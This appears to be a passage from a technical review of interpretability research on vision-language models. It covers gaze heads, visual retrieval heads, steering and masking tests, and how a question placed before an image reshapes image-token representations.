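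They blocked the earlier questions' attention to the image but left the text in place, to test whether those questions help by drawing information from the image or only by mentioning things in it. Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.8 points overall, and attention to the target fell too. The block undid about a quarter of the repairs, so information from the image does help, but most repairs do not need the earlier questions to draw on it. The effect also varies between models. In Gemma-4-E2B, which had the largest rise in attention to the target, puzzles alone multiplied that attention by 1.36, and the block lowered the factor only from 1.55 to 1.53.

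Blocking a few layers at a time in Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers, affected the earlier questions most in layers 16 to 23. The effect on the later question's attention to its target was largest in layers 24 to 31. The other models showed a similar lag of 3 to 11 layers. This extends the route that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues described: one question's tokens take in visual information, and the next question's tokens use it to select which image tokens to attend to.

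Part of the loss in accuracy arises later, while the model writes its answers and can still attend to all the other questions. The first question on the list shows this most clearly, because the causal mask keeps later questions from affecting how the model reads it. Across the 14 models, 127 of 1,384 answers to first questions went from right to wrong when the questions were asked together. Hiding the other questions while the model wrote its first answer reduced that number to 61. Doing the same for every question on the list raised overall accuracy from 60.2 to 62.0 per cent. Asking each question separately gave slightly higher accuracy, 62.8 per cent.

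## Attention heads that follow the question

In a model with a thousand attention heads, a few may be enough to select the region of the image that a question is about. Researchers can use attention weights to find likely heads, which they then test in two ways.

In steering, researchers force the heads to attend to a region they choose. If the answer then describes that region, the heads are steerable. In masking, researchers stop the heads from attending to the image or remove the heads' output. If the answer gets worse, the heads are necessary. Heads can be steerable without being necessary, such as when other heads carry the same information. As with steering vectors, both tests need a random comparison, in this case with randomly chosen other heads.

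### Scoring heads on comic strips

Gandikota and Bau, in *Gaze Heads*, searched Qwen3-VL-8B, whose language model has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 in all. They joined six comic panels into a strip and asked what was happening in the first panel from the left, then in the second, and so on. For each question they recorded how much attention every head sent from the last token of the prompt to each panel. Averaging over 500 strips gave each head a 6-by-6 matrix A, in which A[k, j] is the attention to panel j when the question is about panel k. The gaze score is the mean of the diagonal:

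gaze score = (A[1,1] + A[2,2] + … + A[6,6]) / 6

A head that follows the question might have the matrix below. The numbers are invented, and the rest of each row's attention goes to text.

| Question about | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Panel 5 | Panel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Panel 2 | 0.06 | **0.48** | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
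| Panel 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.44** | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Panel 4 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.42** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Panel 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | **0.44** | 0.06 |
| Panel 6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.48** |

The diagonal adds up to 2.76, so the score is 0.46. An indifferent head has six identical rows. If each row is 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.18, the diagonal contains each of these numbers once and adds up to 0.80. The score is then 0.13, even though this head gives more attention to the image than the first one does.

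An indifferent head can score at most one sixth, because its diagonal adds up to its total attention to the image, which is at most 1. The score also depends on how much attention a head gives the image. A head that gives the image only 10 per cent of its attention, always on the correct panel, scores 0.10, less than the indifferent head above. Gandikota and Bau intended this, because if they had divided each row by its total, heads that hardly use the image could have had a perfect score.

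They called the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads. Most are in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip, these heads attended to the first panel while the model wrote about it, then shifted to the second within a few tokens of the description doing so. A hundred randomly chosen heads did not show this pattern.

### Redirecting the heads

To steer the model, Gandikota and Bau edited the attention scores of the 100 heads before the softmax, adding 10,000 to the scores of the target panel's image tokens and subtracting 10,000 from those of the other panels. They used 500 new strips, made with an image generator so that every panel showed a different scene, and targeted each panel in turn. They asked the model for the main event of each strip, and another language model, Claude Sonnet, picked the panel that best matched each answer.

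The answer matched the target panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. When the question referred to "this panel" without saying which, the answer matched in 79.4 per cent of cases. Redirecting 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6 per cent on the first question, and redirecting all 1,152 heads produced nonsense. Redirecting five gaze heads gave 36 per cent. Redirecting 200 gave 73.0 per cent, which was lower than with 100, because the change began to affect heads necessary for fluent text.

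The target can also change while the model writes. When Gandikota and Bau switched the target every 50 tokens, the model finished one description and began the next. It kept numbering the panels 1, 2, 3, but described whichever panel the heads were attending to.

In photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, redirecting the same heads to an object's box made the model name that object in 76.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25.9 per cent for random heads. For small objects, the figure was 61.7 per cent.

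Seil Kang and colleagues had already introduced localization heads in 2025. These heads attend strongly to the image and concentrate on a small area, and the attention maps of just three of them can outline the object that a phrase refers to. They are selected without testing whether their attention moves when the question changes. Redirecting 100 localization heads in Qwen3-VL-8B gave 60.2 per cent. Redirecting 100 "image heads", chosen only for giving the image unusually much attention for their layer, gave 69.0 per cent. The differences were larger with ten heads, where gaze heads gave 45.3 per cent, localization heads 24.3 and image heads 10.0. The gaze score is therefore better at picking the few most effective heads, but redirecting a head's attention can evidently change the answer even if the head doesn't follow the question.

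The next table shows the results for several models, each with the number of heads that worked best.

| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
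| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set of heads. They suggest that gaze heads may form only if the vision encoder is trained together with the language model, as in the more successful models. LLaVA and Bunny use a frozen encoder. Bunny has the same type of encoder as Ovis, but the two differ in their language models as well as in whether the encoder was trained. The LLaVA models also work at lower resolution, and LLaVA-1.5 had only four columns of image tokens for each panel. Nobody has yet settled the question by training the same model with and without a frozen encoder.

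### Masking heads found from referring expressions

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, looked for attention heads that a model needs to find an object. They used RefCOCO, a set of photographs with phrases that each identify one object. The model has to write the coordinates of a box around that object. The answer counts as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

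Park and colleagues scored each head by how much attention the answer tokens gave to the image tokens inside the true box, whereas the gaze score uses the last token of the prompt. The 20 heads that scored highest on their measure are the visual retrieval heads, which the researchers masked by setting the heads' output to zero.

| Model | No masking | 20 random heads masked | 20 visual retrieval heads masked |
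|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 91.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5% | 88.9% | 32.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 85.8% | 77.8% | 5.0% |

Accuracy collapsed in all eleven models they tried. They examined the errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that the masked model still nearly always wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place. One of the eleven was a version of LLaVA-NeXT. The other LLaVA-NeXT version, which has a different language model, responded only weakly to steering, so a model family can fail the gaze-head test and still depend on a few heads to connect a phrase with its region.

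The heads also matter for questions that don't ask for a box. Masking them in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy from 78.2 to 36.9 per cent on Spatial457, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, and from 88.4 to 74.5 per cent on CountBenchQA's counting questions. Masking random heads changed these scores by less than two points.

The positions of these heads seem to come largely from the language model. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B have different vision encoders but are both built on Llama 3. When Park and colleagues masked the heads in LLaVA-NeXT at the 20 positions they had found in Magma, its accuracy fell to 5.8 per cent, almost as low as when they masked the heads they had found in LLaVA-NeXT itself.

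Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including information it takes from the text. So these results show that the model's performance depends on these heads, but not how much of the drop in performance comes from missing image content. Earlier studies also focus on heads that retrieve information from images, but cover only the retrieval of written words.

### Twelve ways to find the heads

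Gaze heads and visual retrieval heads come from different questions, different images and different tokens. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested how much each of these choices matters. They varied three things:

- the question was either ordinal ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck.");
- the attention came from the last token of the prompt, from the question's tokens or from the answer's tokens;
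- the strips consisted of comic panels or of COCO photographs.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways of finding heads. Gaze heads correspond to using ordinal questions and the last token, while visual retrieval heads correspond to using referring questions and the answer's tokens. Kadir and Sonntag took the top 100 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B under each method and counted how many stayed in the top 100 when they changed one choice.

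| What changes | Heads shared, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Comics or photographs | 84 | 78–91 |
| Type of question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Tokens whose attention counts | 49 | 36–79 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share about nine, so all these methods agree far more than expected by chance. The scores are also reliable, since two halves of the same data give nearly the same heads. But about half of the set depends on which tokens' attention the researcher measures, so a description of "the heads that follow the question" is incomplete without the method used to find them.

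### Steering compared with many random sets

Kadir and Sonntag then tested all 12 sets for both steerability and necessity. For steering, they arranged four photographs in a grid and gave the model four lettered options, one for each photograph. They applied the same bias of 10,000 as in *Gaze Heads* and read the probabilities of the four letters directly, so the test needs no judge. For one option, the score is

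steering score = P(option | heads directed to its photograph) − P(option | heads directed to another photograph)

If the probability of "dog" is 0.70 when the heads attend to the dog and 0.20 when they attend to a different photograph, the score is 0.50. For each of the 12 sets, the researchers also tested 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The table shows the results for heads found on comics, along with the necessity scores.

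| Question | Attention from | Steering, found heads | Steering, random sets (mean) | Necessity, found heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Last token | −0.003 | −0.039 | −0.009 |
| Ordinal | Question | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| Ordinal | Answer | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.017 |
| Referring | Last token | −0.303 | 0.303 | 0.002 |
| Referring | Question | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.116 |
| Referring | Answer | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.030 |

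None of the 12 sets steered clearly better than its random sets. Even in the best case, two of the 20 random sets did at least as well. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing against only one can make almost any set look effective or useless. On 11 other tasks, one layer-matched random set reached 73 per cent of the steering effect of heads found by the gaze-head method.

The size of the bias is a likely reason why random heads can steer. A head might give 80 per cent of its attention to text, 5 per cent to the target region and 15 per cent to the rest of the image. A bias of 3 multiplies the target's weight by about 20 and divides the weight of the rest of the image by the same factor. After the softmax rescales the weights, the target gets 55 per cent and the text 44 per cent. With a bias of 10,000, the target gets all the attention, so the head takes in no text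 and passes image content to later layers, even if it normally doesn't.

A small pilot by Kadir and Sonntag fits this explanation. With a bias of 3, the heads found on comics using referring questions and the question's tokens scored 0.869, while the random sets of heads compared with them averaged −0.103. Gaze heads found on comics scored 0.308, and their random sets averaged −0.134. Both scored higher than all five of their random sets, but gaze heads found on photographs did not. With only five random sets for each comparison, a set with no special role would outscore them all one time in six.

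The critique weakens the claim that gaze heads are special more than it weakens the 83.1 per cent result. In its test, the model chose a letter instead of describing comic panels freely, and the critique didn't repeat the original test with many layer-matched sets of heads. In the original test, Gandikota and Bau found that random heads from layers 20 to 35 stayed below 16 per cent whatever the size of the set, and that a bias of 10 worked almost as well as one of 10,000. However, when they drew the control heads from the lower-scoring half of all heads, the figure rose from 14.6 to 38.6 per cent. Redirecting gaze heads does change what Qwen3-VL-8B describes, but it is still uncertain how much better this works than redirecting other heads in the same layers.

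### Which heads the model needs

To test whether the chosen heads were necessary, Kadir and Sonntag showed the model a single photograph with four lettered options and stopped those heads from attending to the image. They measured how much the probability of the right letter fell, then subtracted the fall for a photograph that showed none of the options.

The heads found using referring questions and the question's tokens gave the clear results, scoring 0.116 when found on comics and 0.126 on photographs. Kadir and Sonntag compared each set with 250 layer-matched random sets, whose scores averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.007. The two scores were 17 and 19 standard deviations above the random average. Gaze heads had no measurable effect on this test. Neither did the 100 heads with the most attention to the image overall, which fits the earlier finding on attention sinks that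 a large attention weight need not mean a large contribution.

The result was highly unusual, at nineteen standard deviations, but the loss itself was modest. The probability of the right letter fell from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model could usually name the object without these heads. The loss was greater when the answer was in one of four photographs in a grid and the researchers hid only that photograph from the heads. The largest possible score on this test was 0.716. Heads found from the question's or the answer's tokens reached between 25 and 53 per cent of that maximum, and heads found from the last token reached at most 1 per cent.

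The heads act while the model processes the question. Blocking their attention to the image only at the question and the options had the full effect, while blocking it only at the last token had none. This may be partly because Kadir and Sonntag's test always lists the possible answers. Salazar and colleagues had found that listing them makes more of the information used to name an object pass through the question's tokens. An open question might depend more on heads that act at the last token.

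The critique mostly confirms the original claim about visual retrieval heads. Park and colleagues had compared these heads with only one set of random heads, but Kadir and Sonntag found that masking random sets had so little effect that an unlucky draw could hardly explain a fall from 91 to 20 per cent. Kadir and Sonntag also blocked only attention to the image, so the losses they measured come from missing image content. Their version of visual retrieval heads had a weak effect on single photographs, with scores of 0.030 and 0.010, and a strong effect on the grid. These heads seem to matter mainly when the model has to pick one region among several.

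It is less clear whether the question's or the answer's tokens are better for finding these heads. In Park and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy was 20.4 per cent after masking 20 heads found from the answer's tokens and 51.1 per cent after masking 20 found from the question's tokens. With 50 heads masked, the order reversed, with 9.3 per cent for the answer's tokens and 7.2 per cent for the question's. Kadir and Sonntag repeated their necessity test on five more models, and heads found from either source mattered more than a random set in all five. Heads found from the last token had little effect in four of these models, but in Qwen3.5-9B they mattered as much as the others.

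### Gaze heads as one step in a longer process

To attend to the correct panel, a head needs information about which panel that is. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) traced this information in Qwen3-VL-8B with activation patching in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. Their images are strips of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape. A question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" follows the image, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

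They paired strips with different questions and chose the letters so that each possible effect of copying vectors from one run into another would produce a different answer. Suppose the answer is in panel 2 in the first run and panel 4 in the second. If the vectors copied from the first run carry the letter itself, the second run gives the letter in panel 2 of the first strip. If they carry only the location, the second run gives the letter in panel 2 of its own strip.

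The experiments separate three steps:

1. At the word "star", 16 binding heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word against the image and determine the location of the star. Copying their output moved the answer to the other run's location in 85.9 per cent of cases. The same number of random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1 per cent.
2. Another 16 heads, which the researchers call relay heads, carry the location to the colon after "Answer".
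3. At the colon, 32 gaze heads in layers 19 to 34 use the location to fetch the letter from the image.

Of these 32 gaze heads, 23 are among the 100 in the earlier paper. Copying the queries of the 32 heads moved the answer to the other location in 74.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.2 per cent for the earlier 100 and about 2 per cent or less for random heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that gaze heads have a specific role. The test also avoids the extreme bias that Kadir and Sonntag criticised, because the copied queries come from a normal run of the model. However, the comparison with random heads favours gaze heads, because a random head's query usually contains no location to transfer.

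The same experiments suggest why gaze heads can seem unnecessary. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the 32 heads from attending to the image, 88.2 per cent of the answers stayed correct. The tokens between "star" and the colon had also taken in the letter, and the model could use that copy. When the researchers blocked those tokens as well, only 2.6 per cent of the answers stayed correct. In the opposite test, only the word "star" and the gaze heads at the colon could attend to the image, and 95.1 per cent of the model's answers were still correct. With random heads in place of the gaze heads, 4.8 per cent were correct.

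Both groups publish the positions of their heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the heads can be compared. Of the 20 visual retrieval heads that Park and colleagues found on RefCOCO, six are binding heads and six are gaze heads, including four that are both. Visual retrieval heads therefore seem to include some that find the location and some that fetch the content. The other 12 are neither, perhaps because writing the coordinates of a box requires different information from reading a letter. Gandikota and colleagues likewise found partly different gaze heads when the model had to name a shape or a drawn object.

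When several panels match the question, the model lists their letters one at a time. The binding heads link the letter it has just written to its panel, and the comma that follows records how far along the strip the list has reached. The model then selects the nearest matching panel not yet listed, usually to the right, and the gaze heads retrieve its letter.

The model can choose the wrong panel or misread the right one. On strips of ten panels, seven of them matching, the most common error was to skip a panel. The gaze heads attended most to the correct next panel in only 25.4 per cent of these skips, against 95.6 per cent of correct answers. In 68.3 per cent of the skips, they attended most to the panel whose letter the model then wrote. On the four-panel task, most errors were letters that did not appear in the image, such as O for Q, and in 97.6 per cent of these cases the gaze heads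 attended to the right panel.

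## How a question placed first changes image tokens

When the image comes first, a model has to match the question against the image at the question's tokens. In *Analysis-by-Proxy*, Baron, Dorfman and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using photographs paired with editing instructions that pick out one object among several. They trained a small network to predict that object's bounding box from the model's internal vectors. The object's location was easiest to predict from the middle layers, and nearly all the information about it came from a few words of the instruction, mostly the nouns and adjectives that define the edit.

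If the question comes first, its words cannot attend to the image, so the model has to match the question to the image later. It can do this in the text that follows the image or by recoding the image tokens themselves.

A question placed first changes the image tokens. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a test in Qwen3-VL-8B that swapped one prompt for another of the same length. No entry of any image token changed when the image came first, but the largest change was 155.7 when the question came first. That number may come from one of the few very large entries typical of attention sinks, so it is a poor guide to the usual change. Abhinandan and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.86 between image tokens that follow a question and the same tokens when the model receives only the image, although models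 often answer less accurately in question-first order. It is harder to determine how the tokens change and whether the model uses the change.

The most direct study is by Song and colleagues, who took the idea from research on biological vision, where goals change how the brain represents a scene. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B with the text before the image. They report that the image tokens for the object the text refers to acquire a mark, and that in later layers the tokens encode the relevant colours and shapes more strongly.

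### Coloured shapes and three tasks

Most of the images are synthetic. Each synthetic image contains three objects (two or three in some later experiments), drawn from six shapes and six colours. No two objects in an image share a shape or a colour. Every object fills a block of 4 by 4 image tokens, so the researchers know which 16 tokens belong to it.

| Task | Example question | Referent |
|---|---|---|
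| Counting | "How many shapes are red in the image?" | Any red object |
| Yes/no | "Is there a circle shape in the image?" | The circle, if there is one |
| Spatial | "What shapes are above the green square?" | The object above the square |

In the counting and yes/no tasks, the question mentions the referent's colour or shape. In the spatial task, the question names only the landmark, here the green square, not the referent. The researchers compare the referent only with the third object.

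Song and colleagues also chose 100 photographs from COCO to test whether the results extend beyond coloured shapes. Each photograph shows at most four objects, all of different kinds, with three of them clearly arranged from left to right. The researchers used the dataset's object outlines to identify each object's tokens.

### A mark on the referent

Song and colleagues call this mark a reference representation. They detected it with linear probes that predict whether a question is about a given object. They trained a separate probe for each layer and task, on 1,000 images with equal numbers of referents and non-referents. Each probe's input was an object's 16 tokens joined into one vector. In all three tasks, accuracy started near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers.

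In the control runs, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer. The text before the image was empty, a list of the three objects in the image, or a list of three objects not in the image, while the labels still came from the original questions. Song and colleagues take the chance accuracy as confirmation that goal-directed language causes the change, but these controls were almost certain to give that result.

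Suppose an image shows a blue square with a red heart on its left and a yellow star on its right. The heart is the referent if the question asks what is to the left of the square, and the star is if it asks what is to the right. In a control run, the model receives neither question. Its image tokens therefore contain no information about which question the researchers used to label the heart, and even a perfect probe would do no better than chance. The controls rule out accidental clues in the images, such as referents appearing more often in one corner. They don't show whether the text has to be a question.

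A more informative control would single out an object without asking about it, for example "There is something to the left of the blue square." If a probe trained on questions also picked out the heart after this sentence, the mark would indicate that the text refers to the object, whether or not the answer depends on it. It would also help to test the blue square, which the model needs to answer the question. The mark should appear there if it covers everything relevant to the task, but not if it covers only the referent.

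### Adding and removing the mark

To test whether the model uses the mark, Song and colleagues turned it into a steering vector, the average difference between an object's tokens when it is the referent and when it is not. Both sets of tokens come from running the same image with two prompts that differ in which object is the referent.

They computed this average difference for each layer and task and scaled it to length 1. The object's colour and shape largely cancel because the object is the same in both runs. A single difference may still contain a trace of the word "red" from the question, but averaging over many colours and shapes should remove most of it.

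For counting and yes/no questions, the second prompt was about an attribute missing from the image. For spatial questions, it reversed the relation, for example by swapping left and right. The researchers also used negations, such as "How many not circle shapes?", but the vectors from these pairs worked poorly in InternVL3-8B, so they dropped the negation pairs for that model's counting and yes/no tasks.

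The vectors were tested on 1,000 examples that the model had answered correctly. In the counting task, adding the vector to a shape was meant to change a count of 1 to 2, and subtracting it was meant to change the count to 0. In the yes/no task, the same operations were meant to make a circle seem present or absent. In the spatial task, the vector was subtracted from the referent and added to the object on the other side of the landmark, so that the model would name that object instead.

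In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this succeeded in about 60 per cent of counting examples and in nearly all examples of the other two tasks. A vector from one task generally worked in the others, but the spatial vector did not transfer well to counting. One possible reason is that a spatial question here always has exactly one referent, so its mark may indicate a unique object, while counting needs a mark that can apply to several objects at once.

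The vectors from coloured shapes also worked on photographs. When the model was asked to name the objects to the left of a bottle, the vectors could make it name the wine glass to the right instead. An answer counted as a success only if it mentioned the new object and left out the original one. On photographs, vectors from a different task worked less well than vectors from the same task, but still much better than random ones. This transfer is the best evidence that the mark is general, since a vector that encoded only "red" or "circle" would do little to change an answer from one household object to another.

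A large random vector can also turn a count of 1 into 0, or a "yes" into a "no", because damaging an object's tokens may be enough to make the model miss the object. Song and colleagues therefore kept their steering vectors weaker than the strength at which random vectors began to cause these changes. Changes from 0 to 1, or from "no" to "yes", are more convincing because it is hard to see how damage to a blue cross could make a model count it as green.

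The researchers also added the vector in 15 consecutive layers, more than half of the 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and chose the block of layers and the strength that worked best on separate images. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the additions accumulate. If the 15 added vectors pointed in the same direction, the total change could be 15 times the change made in one layer, which may be far more than a question produces. The experiment shows that the direction can control the answer, but not which layers the model normally uses it in, or whether a question normally adds enough of it to have that effect.

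Steering one layer at a time, at the strength that real questions produce, would address both problems. Activation patching between two real runs would avoid artificial vectors.

### The same strategy in lists of words

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) have already run an experiment of this kind on text, in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave Llama-70B, a language model without vision, lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit. When the question came after the list, a small set of attention heads in the middle layers used the question to select the right item, much as gaze heads select a panel. Copying these heads' queries from a prompt about fruit into a prompt about vehicles made the model pick the fruit in the new list. This worked for 86 per cent of such prompt pairs.

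When the question came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was now checking each item as it read it and storing the result in the item's own vectors. To test this, they replaced every item's vectors with those for the same word in neutral text, which would contain no such result. The model was about 99 per cent accurate in both orders before the replacement. Afterwards, its accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent with the question first and 96.1 per cent with the question last.

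The question-last result shows that the replacement itself causes a loss of about three percentage points. The loss is much larger when the question comes first, so most of it must come from removing something the question had added to the items.

They also moved the mark to a wrong item by giving that item vectors from a prompt in which it had been the right answer, and giving the other items vectors from prompts in which they had been wrong. At the same time, they copied the last two tokens of the prompt from a run with a different question. When they copied these tokens in the early to middle layers, the model chose the marked item, even though that item fitted neither question. When the question came last, moving the mark had hardly any effect.

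These vectors all came from normal runs, so the marks had their natural strength. The attention heads that select items also stayed partly active when the question came first, which suggests that a model can use both recoding and selection at once.

The same test should be possible with images. Researchers could put "How many shapes are red?" before a picture, then replace the red heart's tokens with those from a run in which neutral text of the same length came before the same picture. The length matters because a token's position also affects its processing. If the model then failed to count the heart, that would mean it needs what the question added to the heart's tokens. The result for Llama-70B makes this plausible, but Llama-70B is about nine times as large as the models Song and colleagues studied, and a word in a list is much simpler to mark than a group of image patches.

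### Stronger colours and shapes

The mark indicates which object matters. The other effect that Song and colleagues report concerns what the tokens encode about an object, and they call it attribute modulation. To measure it, they needed a direction for each colour and shape. They call these directions concept vectors:

concept vector for red = (mean over red objects − mean over all objects) / length of this difference

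The means come from 1,000 images with no text before them, so the question cannot influence the direction. This assumes that a colour corresponds to a direction in the image tokens even without a prompt, which is reasonable given the results in *Beyond the Vocabulary*. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) gave three models photographs without text and used a statistical method to split the image tokens into independent directions. They found directions for kinds of object and for positions in the image, and some for colours.

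Song and colleagues measure how strongly a token encodes a concept by projecting the token onto a concept vector, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. They do this for each of an object's 16 tokens, with a separate concept vector for each position in the block, and average the 16 projections.

In an invented example with two entries per vector, the mean over red objects is (5, 6) and the mean over all objects is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the concept vector for red is (0.6, 0.8). If the mean over blue objects is (−2, 5), the same calculation gives (−0.8, 0.6) as the concept vector for blue. The table shows the projections for one token from a red heart in this example.

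| Token from the red heart | Projection onto red | Projection onto blue |
|---|---|---|
| After a plain description: (2.2, 4.6) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| After "Focus on the color": (2.8, 5.4) | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| The first vector made 20 per cent longer: (2.64, 5.52) | 6.0 | 1.2 |

The colour prompt raises the projection onto red by 1 and leaves blue unchanged, the pattern expected from selective amplification. The last row shows that lengthening a token's vector without changing its direction can produce nearly the same pattern.

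Song and colleagues made three comparisons, each averaged across 5,000 images. The first compared prompts telling the model to focus on each object's shape or colour with a baseline prompt that simply described the image. The shape prompt mainly raised the projections onto the objects' true shapes, and the colour prompt mainly raised those onto their true colours.

The next comparison used two large overlapping objects. The model was told to describe only the object in front or only the one behind, with no colour or shape named in the prompt. The projections still shifted towards the colour and shape of the chosen object. The final comparison used pairs of spatial questions, such as what is to the left or to the right of the blue square. In the late layers, an object's tokens encoded its colour and shape more strongly when the question was about that object.

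As a control, they also measured projections onto colours and shapes absent from the image. These projections changed little in the overlapping-object and spatial comparisons. When they compared the shape prompt with the colour prompt, projections onto true shapes rose and those onto absent shapes fell, while projections onto true colours fell and those onto absent colours rose. They interpret this as active suppression of the attributes the prompt does not select.

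A simpler explanation follows from how the concept vectors are defined. Each shape's vector measures how that shape differs from the mean over all objects. If the six shapes are equally common, the six vectors add up to zero, so a token that moves towards "square" must move away from the other five shapes on average. If the vectors are also about equally long and the projection onto "square" rises by 1, the projections onto the other five fall by an average of about 0.2. Amplifying the true shape would therefore lower the projections onto absent shapes, on average, without any separate suppression.

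If the vectors only got longer, their projections onto an object's shape and colour would rise together, so added length cannot explain why shape prompts favour shape and colour prompts favour colour. Song and colleagues also tested this with cosine similarity, which does not depend on length. They made 36 images, one for each combination of colour and shape, and asked about either the shape or the colour. After the colour question, the vectors for objects of the same colour became more alike, and shape affected similarity less, although still more than colour did. In the spatial comparison, the projections onto the referent's colour and shape both rise, so longer vectors could explain part of the result. Scaling all tokens to the same length before measuring the projections would show how much.

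The amplification in the spatial task appears several layers after the probes can first detect the mark. Song and colleagues suggest that the model first identifies the relevant object and then sharpens that object's attributes. This order is plausible, but some of the delay may come from the difference in methods, because a probe trained to find a difference can detect a fainter one than a projection onto a fixed direction can.

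### Freezing the object's tokens

Song and colleagues tested whether the amplification affects the answer by freezing the vectors of the referent's tokens from a chosen layer onwards. The rest of the model ran as usual and could still attend to these tokens. The question was spatial and ended with an instruction to give only the object's colour or shape.

They measured the model's confidence with the logit gap. A logit is the score that a model gives a possible next word before the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

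gap = logit of the referent's colour − logit of the other object's colour

change in gap = gap with freezing − gap without freezing

Suppose the referent is red and the other object is blue. If "red" has a logit of 14 and "blue" has 9, the gap is 5, and "red" is about 148 times as likely as "blue". If freezing changes the logits to 12.5 and 10, the gap falls to 2.5 and the change is −2.5. "Red" is now only about 12 times as likely, but the model still answers "red".

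Freezing reduced the final gap for both colour and shape, whichever layer it began in. The reduction was smaller when freezing began later, but it occurred even when freezing began in the last layers, where the amplification is strongest. Song and colleagues conclude that the amplification helps shape the answer.

But freezing stops every later update to the object's tokens, including many that may have nothing to do with the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Kitano and colleagues found that directions for position become much more common in the late layers even without any text, and freezing would stop these changes too. Freezing also gives the last layers vectors in a form they never received during training, which could lower confidence by itself.

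In *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026) placed the image before the question, so the question could not change the image tokens. They froze all the image tokens after layer 24 and measured accuracy on four sets of questions. Qwen3-VL-8B lost at most 0.3 percentage points, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost at most 1.0. Without freezing, the image tokens' vectors would have kept changing a great deal in these layers, but those changes had little influence on the answer. They call such updates answer-silent.

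If freezing is harmless when the question comes last, the loss of confidence in question-first order may well come from what the question adds. But late updates to image tokens may matter very little in either order, because a gap can shrink from 5 to 2.5 without changing any answers. The two experiments used different models and measures, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

The next step is to freeze the same object's tokens in the same model in both orders and measure the logit gap. Freezing the other object, or a patch of background, would show whether the effect is specific to the referent's tokens. The most specific test would let the tokens update normally and remove only the extra projection onto the referent's own colour. If the gap still shrank, the amplification would account for at least the part that disappeared.

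Song and colleagues did intervene on the colour direction, but in a different form, adding concept vectors to the tokens of either the referent or the other object in layers 20, 22 and 24. The logit gap changed much more when they intervened on the referent. They take this as evidence that the amplification is local to the referent and affects the answer. But selection alone could produce this result. A model that has to name the heart's colour will read it from the heart's tokens, so adding colour there should have a larger effect even if the question had not amplified anything.

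### How much the late layers can contribute

No other group seems to have repeated these experiments yet. The study's two models give broadly similar results. Several other papers from 2026 are indirectly relevant because they test how much a model depends on what its layers do to image tokens.

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) included the same two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They replaced the image tokens in a late layer with those from an earlier layer and let the model continue. The resulting captions had nearly the same meaning as the originals, even when the layers were far apart. Replacing text tokens in the same way damaged the captions, and the damage grew as the layers got further apart. However, a request for a caption does not single out any object, so the image tokens may have had no mark to lose. A caption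 could also get a colour wrong and still score as close to the original in overall meaning.

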